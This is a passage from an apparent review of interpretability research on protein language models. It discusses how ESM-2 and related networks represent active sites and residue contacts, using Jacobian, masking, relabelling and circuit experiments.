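A feature can also look worse than it is because curators have not annotated every structure it detects. Suppose a feature is active only on true copies of a motif, but curators have labelled just 60% of the active positions. Its precision appears to be 0.6 instead of 1, and its F1 is 0.75 even with perfect recall.

Simon and Zou used a learned feature to find a label apparently missing from the protein database Swiss-Prot. The feature was active on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot annotated the motif in all but one of the proteins where the feature was highly active, and a second database, InterPro, recorded a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. Another feature led them to missing labels for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes.

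These findings are some of the best evidence that features can go beyond the list researchers used to select them. But researchers can make almost any feature look accurate by explaining away its errors after the fact. A fair procedure would check all of a feature's apparent errors in the second database and compare the result with that for randomly chosen proteins that lack the annotation. The second database should also use different evidence, since two databases that search for the same sequence pattern will make the same mistakes.

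Lu and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because missing annotations count as errors. This holds only for that source of error, since family resemblance can inflate the scores.

### Agreement with biology and fidelity to the model

Some researchers require an explanation of a network to agree with known biology as well as with evidence about the network itself. In *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning*, Dutta, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation can be faithful to a model and still biologically meaningless. They trained a network to classify enzymes from ESM-2 activations and a map of which amino acids are close together. They then required the amino acids most important to its decisions to be types common in active sites, lie deep in the protein and form a compact group. They also expected the important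 contacts to link distant parts of the chain.

Their network also sorted the amino acids of each protein into eight groups, without any labels for active sites. The groups that contained a known active site were 1.85 times as important to the classification as the others. But the network had learned from enzyme labels and received structural information as input. It also passes information between neighbouring amino acids, which could make the important ones cluster together regardless of their function. Comparing them with random sets of amino acids, as Dutta and colleagues did for compactness, does not rule this out. Compact sets chosen at random would be a better control.

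Agreement with known biology is the better test for learning about proteins, but it can mislead researchers who want to learn about the network. Suppose a network identifies enzymes by a quirk of the species that most of its training examples came from. A faithful explanation would include the quirk and make no biological sense. An explanation based on the active site would be wrong, even though it seemed plausible. Researchers who discard implausible explanations would never find out about the quirk.

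Researchers can combine an intervention with a laboratory result to check what a model has learned. Biologists established the function of the human protein TMEM68 only in 2023, when they found that it makes fats and that one amino acid, histidine 130, is essential for this. Lu and colleagues had kept TMEM68 and its relatives out of the training on function and sites for their model, RumiFold, although a later training set included the cow version without a label for its function or active site. When RumiFold identified the function of TMEM68, it gave histidine 130 more attention than any of the other 323 amino acids. Erasing that position from the model's internal values lowered its predicted probability of catalytic activity from 0.85 to 0.65, while erasing any of 24 similarly buried positions elsewhere had no measurable effect.

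Lu and colleagues do not present this as a discovery, since a comparison with related enzymes would also point to histidine 130, and they chose the protein for the purpose. Across 369 other enzymes, RumiFold's attention distinguished active sites from other positions only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried.

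## Protein contacts: learned structure or stored fragments?

A contact is a relation between two amino acids, whereas an active-site label applies to only one. Laboratories can also measure contacts directly, so contacts allow a fuller test of what kind of structure a protein model has learned. Most of the evidence concerns ESM-2, which was trained only to fill in hidden amino acids.

### Why touching amino acids vary together

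Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 30 touches a negatively charged one at position 150, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 30 negative, the two repel each other and the fold becomes less stable. The mutation is more likely to survive if position 150 then becomes positive. Over time, related proteins accumulate many such paired changes.

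To find contacts, biologists line up the sequences of related proteins so that corresponding positions form columns. Suppose half the proteins have lysine (positively charged) in column 30 and glutamate (negatively charged) in column 150, and the other half have the reverse. Each column looks random on its own, but either one predicts the other perfectly.

Correlation alone also produces false contacts. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C tend to vary together as well. For example, the correlation might be 0.5 for each touching pair and 0.25 for A and C. In the inverse of this correlation matrix, the entry for A and C is exactly zero, so the indirect link disappears. Zhang and colleagues used a linear model of this kind as their baseline,

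W = −(C + λI)⁻¹

where C holds the covariances between all amino acids at all positions, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable when the alignment has few sequences.

ESM-2 receives one sequence at a time, but covariation between positions is visible only across many sequences. The network can use these correlations only if its weights already store them in some form.

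### Reading contacts from a network

ESM-2's contact head predicts contacts from attention weights, like the small model that Rao and colleagues fitted. *DTIAM* (2023), a paper on how drugs bind to proteins, gives its formula:

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ βₗₖ · aₗₖ(i, j)))

Here aₗₖ(i, j) is the attention between positions i and j in head k of layer l, and developers fit the weights β to proteins with known structures. Even this much fitting may be unnecessary. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, used the known structures of ten proteins only to choose the ten best heads, then took the unweighted average of their attention.

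Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that used no known structures at all. Their categorical Jacobian works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original sequence x and record f(x), its score for each of the 20 amino acids at every position.
2. Change position i to amino acid a, run the network again, and record how much the score for each amino acid b changes at each position j: J(i, a, j, b) = f(x with a at i)(j, b) − f(x)(j, b). Repeat this for every position and amino acid.
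3. After centring these numbers and making them symmetric, reduce the 400 values for each pair of positions to one: c(i, j) = √(Σ J(i, a, j, b)²), where the sum runs over a and b.
4. Subtract the background, which is the average score of position i times that of position j, divided by the overall average.

The last step corrects for positions that respond strongly to changes anywhere and would otherwise seem to be in contact with every other position. If positions i and j have average scores of 2 and 3 and the overall average is 2, the background for the pair is 3, and subtracting it reduces a raw score of 5 to 2. For a protein of 100 amino acids, the method takes 1,901 runs and reduces 4 million numbers to a map of 10,000.

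On a linear model, this procedure returns the model's pairwise weights, regardless of how much the input is changed. But on ESM-2, slightly changing the numbers that encode an amino acid revealed little about contacts, and replacing the amino acid altogether worked best.

Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on 1,431 proteins of 200 to 600 amino acids. For a protein of length L, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs of amino acids more than 24 positions apart in the sequence and counted how many were less than 10 ångströms apart in the measured structure.

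| Method | What it needs | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | an alignment of related sequences | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 (3 billion weights) | the network | 0.80 |
| Contact head of the same network | the network and known structures | 0.87 |

The Jacobian uses no probe, so its precision of 0.80 cannot come from one that learned about folding. Known structures can account for at most the additional 0.07 that the contact head achieves. The Jacobian also measures changes in the network's predictions, so its success shows that ESM-2 uses relations between touching positions when it predicts amino acids. A contact map read from attention weights could not show this.

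The proteins in this comparison were favourable cases because they all had more than 1,000 known relatives. On the same collection, Parsan and colleagues found that the 3-billion-weight version of ESM-2 gave more accurate Jacobian maps than the 8-million-weight version for nearly every protein. The pairwise weights from the Jacobian also became more similar to those of the linear model as ESM-2 grew, but the similarity levelled off at about 150 million weights.

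### Physics, families or fragments

Zhang and colleagues consider three explanations for these results:

- *Folding physics:* the network has learned how a chain of amino acids folds, and works out the contacts from that.
- *Family models:* the network stores a separate model of covarying positions for each protein family, recognises the family from the whole sequence, and applies its model.
- *Fragment pairs:* the network stores which short stretches of sequence tend to touch, and at what separation. Different families may share these pairs.

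The main evidence against the physics explanation is that ESM-2, at every size, predicts structure much better for proteins with many similar sequences in its training data. A model that had learned the physics should do about as well on proteins with no similar sequences, because the same physical laws apply to them.

Alternative splicing provides a second piece of evidence. In this process, a cell joins different exons of one gene to make several versions of a protein, some of which lack part of a folded domain. For example, one version of human myoglobin lacks two helices that cover a patch of water-avoiding amino acids in the full protein. Without them, the patch is exposed to water and the shortened chain is unlikely to keep its shape. Yet ESMFold predicted a structure within 0.81 ångströms of the corresponding part of the full protein. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 such variants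 and found the same tendency in many of them, often with high confidence scores.

This evidence is less direct, for two reasons. Nobody has measured the structures of these variants, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. ESMFold also adds a folding module trained on solved structures, which come mostly from proteins that fold well, so the error could come from this module and not from ESM-2. AlphaFold2, which is not a language model, made the same mistake. The results are evidence against a general and reliable knowledge of folding, but ESM-2 may still have learned some physical regularities.

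### Hiding most of the protein

To test whether the network relies on family models or fragment pairs, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two stretches of 11 amino acids that the contact head predicted to touch. They then revealed more of the sequence next to the two stretches, at random positions, or at random positions at least 30 places away. Adjacent positions should help much more than scattered ones if the network recognises fragments, but only about as much if it needs to recognise the family.

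They measured

recovery = Σ aᵢⱼ · bᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢⱼ²

where a is the predicted probability of contact with the full sequence visible and b the probability with most of it hidden. If every probability fell by half, recovery would be 0.5. They counted a contact as recovered above that value. The last column of the table adds the two stretches to the revealed positions.

| Distance between the centres of the stretches | Pairs tested | Revealed on each outer side when half the pairs recovered | Visible in total |
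|---|---|---|---|
| 15 places | 4,022 | about 16 | 54 |
| 50 to 100 places | 1,273 | 22 | 66 |
| more than 100 places | 304 | 30 | 82 |

Revealing adjacent positions was about three times as effective as revealing random ones for nearby stretches, and about 2.5 times as effective for distant ones. Recovery was often sudden. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, two helices touch although their centres are 196 positions apart in the sequence. The contact head did not predict this contact with 13 amino acids revealed on each side, but recovered it completely with 14. Among the pairs that recovered, a single additional step raised recovery by more than 0.5 for 82% of nearby pairs and 64% of the most distant ones.

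These results fit the idea of fragment pairs well. The network can predict a contact from the sequence around two places and the distance between them, which the hidden positions still show. The jumps suggest that the network either recognises a fragment or does not. If it calculated forces, the jumps would be surprising, because the fourteenth amino acid from the end of a helix would rarely determine whether that helix touches another.

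But a stretch of 40 adjacent amino acids may also be enough to identify a protein's family, and may be a better clue than 40 scattered ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that the revealed stretches might have helped the network match the full protein. In some cases, it predicted contacts in parts of the sequence that were still hidden, so it recognised more than the stretches it was given. The experiment shows that ESM-2 does not need the whole sequence, but leaves open whether it stores whole families. A more direct test would combine a fragment from one family with a compatible fragment from another, at the right distance. A network that stores fragment pairs independently of families should still predict the contact.

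Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much storage family models would need. There are about 20,000 known families. If the average protein has 256 positions, it has 32,640 pairs of positions, each with 20 · 20 = 400 combinations of amino acids. Storing every value would take 20,000 · 32,640 · 400, or about 261 billion numbers. Storing values only for pairs in contact would take about 4 billion, assuming four contacts per position and counting each pair once. ESM-2 stops improving much at a similar size, roughly 3 billion weights.

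The estimate rules out storing a complete model of each family, but not a smaller model that contains only the family's contacts. Sharing fragments between families would reduce storage further, which may be how versions with far fewer than 4 billion weights also predict many contacts. The fragments would then be reusable parts, and the network would compose its contact map from them, even if it stored each pair of fragments as a template.

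### Renaming the amino acids

The Jacobian's weights resemble those of the linear model, so ESM-2 might compute contacts in the same way. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this by renaming all 20 amino acids consistently in every sequence of a family. If lysine becomes tryptophan and glutamate becomes glycine, columns 30 and 150 contain tryptophan and glycine, but each column still predicts the other perfectly.

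The linear model must give the same contacts as before. Renaming reorders the rows and columns of C, so the new matrix is QᵀCQ, where Q is a matrix that only reorders. Its inverse is

(QᵀCQ + λI)⁻¹ = Qᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹Q

which is the old inverse in the new order. Each pair of positions keeps the same 400 values, shuffled among themselves. The sum of their squares does not change, and neither does the contact score. The proof requires that λ be the same for every amino acid and that gaps in the alignment keep their own symbol.

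Batra and Keluskar then measured the overlap, the share of a model's L/2 highest-scoring contacts that it still predicts after the renaming. They compared random renaming with swaps within six groups of similar amino acids, such as lysine and arginine, which are both positively charged. Five amino acids have no similar partner, so they kept their names in the within-group swaps. Batra and Keluskar averaged the ESM-2 values over nine proteins of 51 to 164 amino acids and tested the other networks on fewer proteins.

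| Model | Random renaming | Renaming within similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million weights | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| AMPLIFY, another single-sequence model | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| MSA Transformer, which receives an alignment | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| Linear model | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Random renaming destroyed almost all of ESM-2's predictions, and larger versions did no better. The contact head failed in the same way as the Jacobian. On the protein ubiquitin, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the linear model's stayed at 0.316.

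The number of changes does not explain the difference between the two conditions. Swaps within groups renamed 15 amino acids, but when Batra and Keluskar randomly renamed only ten, overlap was still just 0.100. On the protein cytochrome c, swaps within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and left about 36 of 52 predicted contacts in place, while random substitutions at the same positions left about one. Swaps within groups did not protect the contacts in every protein, however, and on protein G they reduced the overlap to 0.071.

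### Whether the test is fair

One objection is that a renamed sequence looks like no protein in the training data, so any network might fail on it. To address this, Batra and Keluskar measured how improbable each sequence was under ESM-2. With random renaming, improbability stopped rising once six amino acids had new names, but the overlap kept falling, from 0.354 to 0.015. With swaps within groups, improbability kept rising while the overlap stayed above 0.65.

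This shows that improbability alone does not determine the overlap, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Improbability still accounted for about half of the variation in overlap. Improbability may also stop rising because the network's predictions are already close to useless, even though the sequence keeps becoming less familiar.

Another problem with the linear model comparison is that Batra and Keluskar refitted that model to the renamed alignment, so it could learn the new names, while ESM-2 could not. The MSA Transformer's failure partly addresses this, because that model receives the renamed alignment as input. But its weights also come from training on proteins with the usual names. A network trained from the start on renamed proteins should learn equally well, since the names are arbitrary symbols. Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that such a network might pass.

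The failure also doesn't show whether ESM-2 learned physics, stored families or stored fragments, because all three explanations predict it. A renamed sequence describes a different molecule, which would almost certainly not fold into the same shape, so a network that had learned physics perfectly should change its predictions. A network that stores families or fragments has to recognise them by their amino acids, so renaming should disrupt its predictions too. The test refutes only the idea that ESM-2 detects covariation regardless of which amino acids are involved, which it could hardly do from a single sequence.

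The swaps within groups are more informative. One such version of ubiquitin had changes at 64 of its 76 positions, but ESM-2 still predicted most of the same contacts. If the model stores fragments, it cannot be storing them as exact strings. It must treat similar amino acids as roughly interchangeable, like the synonyms in the artificial grammars. This effect was stronger in larger versions of ESM-2. It is also expected from physics, since a protein can often keep its fold when similar amino acids replace one another.

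### Contacts in proteins without close relatives

Thorstenson tested how much contact prediction depends on familiar proteins. Of 553 proteins whose structures appeared after ESM-2's training data, only 56 had no close relative in a large sequence database. After removing short proteins and using ten to choose attention heads, Thorstenson had 29 left for the test. On these, the Jacobian of the 650-million-weight ESM-2 had a precision of 0.369, compared with 0.733 on a sample of the proteins from Zhang and colleagues. The average of ten attention heads (0.459) and the best single head (0.396) both did better than the Jacobian on the 29 proteins.

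Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, because the new proteins may also be harder. Overlap could account for up to half of the earlier precision. The remaining precision is far above what random guessing would achieve, since in ubiquitin, for instance, only about 5% of the pairs that Batra and Keluskar considered are in contact.

A network that stores only models of protein families should fail on a protein whose family was not in its training data, while one that stores fragments shared across families should partly succeed. The results fit the second case, but the filter removed only relatives that shared at least half of their amino acids. More distant relatives often have the same fold, so some of the tested proteins may still belong to families in the training data.

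In the version with 650 million weights, the attention head that was best overall was the best one for fewer than half of the proteins, which hints that heads specialise. Thorstenson suggests that different heads may handle different structural motifs, but this is untested. Contacts were much harder to read from two networks that predict each amino acid only from the ones before it. The best head of the larger network had a precision of 0.193, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2 on the same proteins.

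### A circuit that does not depend on stored fragments

Protein models use a general rule for at least one long-range relation. Many proteins contain two copies of a segment, often with some differences between them. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in one copy and studied how two later models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill it in. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that preserves most of the model's performance when the other components are given activations from an altered sequence.

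In ESM-3, the circuit works in three stages:

1. In the early layers, some attention heads collect information from positions at fixed distances, and some neurons respond to groups of similar amino acids. Together they describe the surroundings of each position.
2. In the middle layers, a few "induction heads" attend from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy, and raise the probability of the amino acid there.
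3. In the last layers, neurons adjust the final probabilities.

The models were right more than 99% of the time when the copies were identical, even in random sequences that resemble no natural protein. A random segment cannot be a stored fragment, so the models must be comparing the two copies. Accuracy was about 79% on natural copies that differed in up to half of their positions. The circuit for inexact copies also worked on exact ones, but the circuits for exact copies did not fully work on inexact ones.

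ESM-3 trained partly on structures, but ESM-C trained only on sequences and has a similar circuit, so the circuit can form without training on structures. The neurons for similar amino acids may help explain why contact maps can persist when amino acids are swapped for others in the same group, although that experiment used different models. But the circuit does not explain contacts, because copying requires two stretches to be alike, and stretches that touch need only fit together. Pomerants and colleagues mention earlier work that traced circuits for contacts, but only in two proteins.

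### Local geometry inside ESM-2

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the smallest version of ESM-2. They then tested whether the shape of the protein chain within ten places of an amino acid predicts where each feature is active. In the fourth of the model's six layers, the relation was statistically significant for 93% of features but strong for only about 6%, which scored above 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.01 and perfect prediction gives 1.

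They then removed features from the activations and measured how the contact head's predictions changed. One feature was related to how far apart in the chain neighbouring amino acids are. Removing it mostly affected predicted contacts between positions 13 to 48 apart, and the effect grew steadily with the share of the feature they removed. In a larger test with 200 features and 947 proteins, removing a feature often changed the related geometric property more than removing a comparable control feature did.

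This suggests that ESM-2 has internal features for the shapes of short stretches of protein, as one would expect if it recognises fragments. But the experiment is preliminary. Most of the geometry came from AlphaFold's predictions, which may share ESM-2's errors. The contact head is a probe, so a change in its output does not show that ESM-2's amino acid predictions depend on the feature. Repeating the removals with the categorical Jacobian would test whether they do.

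### Geometry that was trained in

The clearest geometric features come from ESMFold's folding module. It has 48 blocks, each with one list of numbers for every amino acid and another for every pair. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained probes first on ESM-2's last-layer activations alone, then on those activations plus features from the folding module. The table gives the probes' AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

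| Property | ESM-2 activations | With folding module |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two amino acids touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether an amino acid is part of an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether an amino acid is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The module adds much information about pairs of amino acids and almost none about single ones. Probes can also recover the distance between two amino acids from the lists for pairs, which they could barely do from the lists for single amino acids. But developers trained the module on solved structures, with a loss that measures errors in the predicted shape. Its geometric features therefore did not emerge without labels, and they are no evidence about what a network learns from masked prediction.

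The score of 0.636 is compatible with the success of ESM-2's contact head because the two methods use different parts of the network. The contact head uses attention weights, which are computed for pairs of positions, while Liu and colleagues combined the final activations of two separate positions. The low score shows that contacts are hard to read from those activations with a simple probe, but not that ESM-2 lacks the information.

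### Contacts without a complete fold

To fully represent a fold, a network would need a single description of the chain that determines all the contacts. The contacts would then be consistent with one another. For example, if residue A is within 8 ångströms of residue B, and B is within 8 of residue C, then A and C cannot be more than 16 apart. A network that predicts each contact from its own pair of fragments could have a precision of 0.80 and still predict combinations that no real chain could form, much as the taxi model predicted valid turns without a coherent map. The masking and renaming tests do not show whether a network has a single description of the chain. Researchers could test this by changing one contact inside the network and seeing whether the others adjust.

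The evidence supports the claim that ESM-2 represents many of the contacts that make up a fold, learned them without structural labels, and uses them to predict amino acids. It seems to find these contacts by recognising stretches of sequence in which similar amino acids can replace one another. This goes beyond memorising exact sequences, but it isn't enough to predict how an unfamiliar chain would fold.
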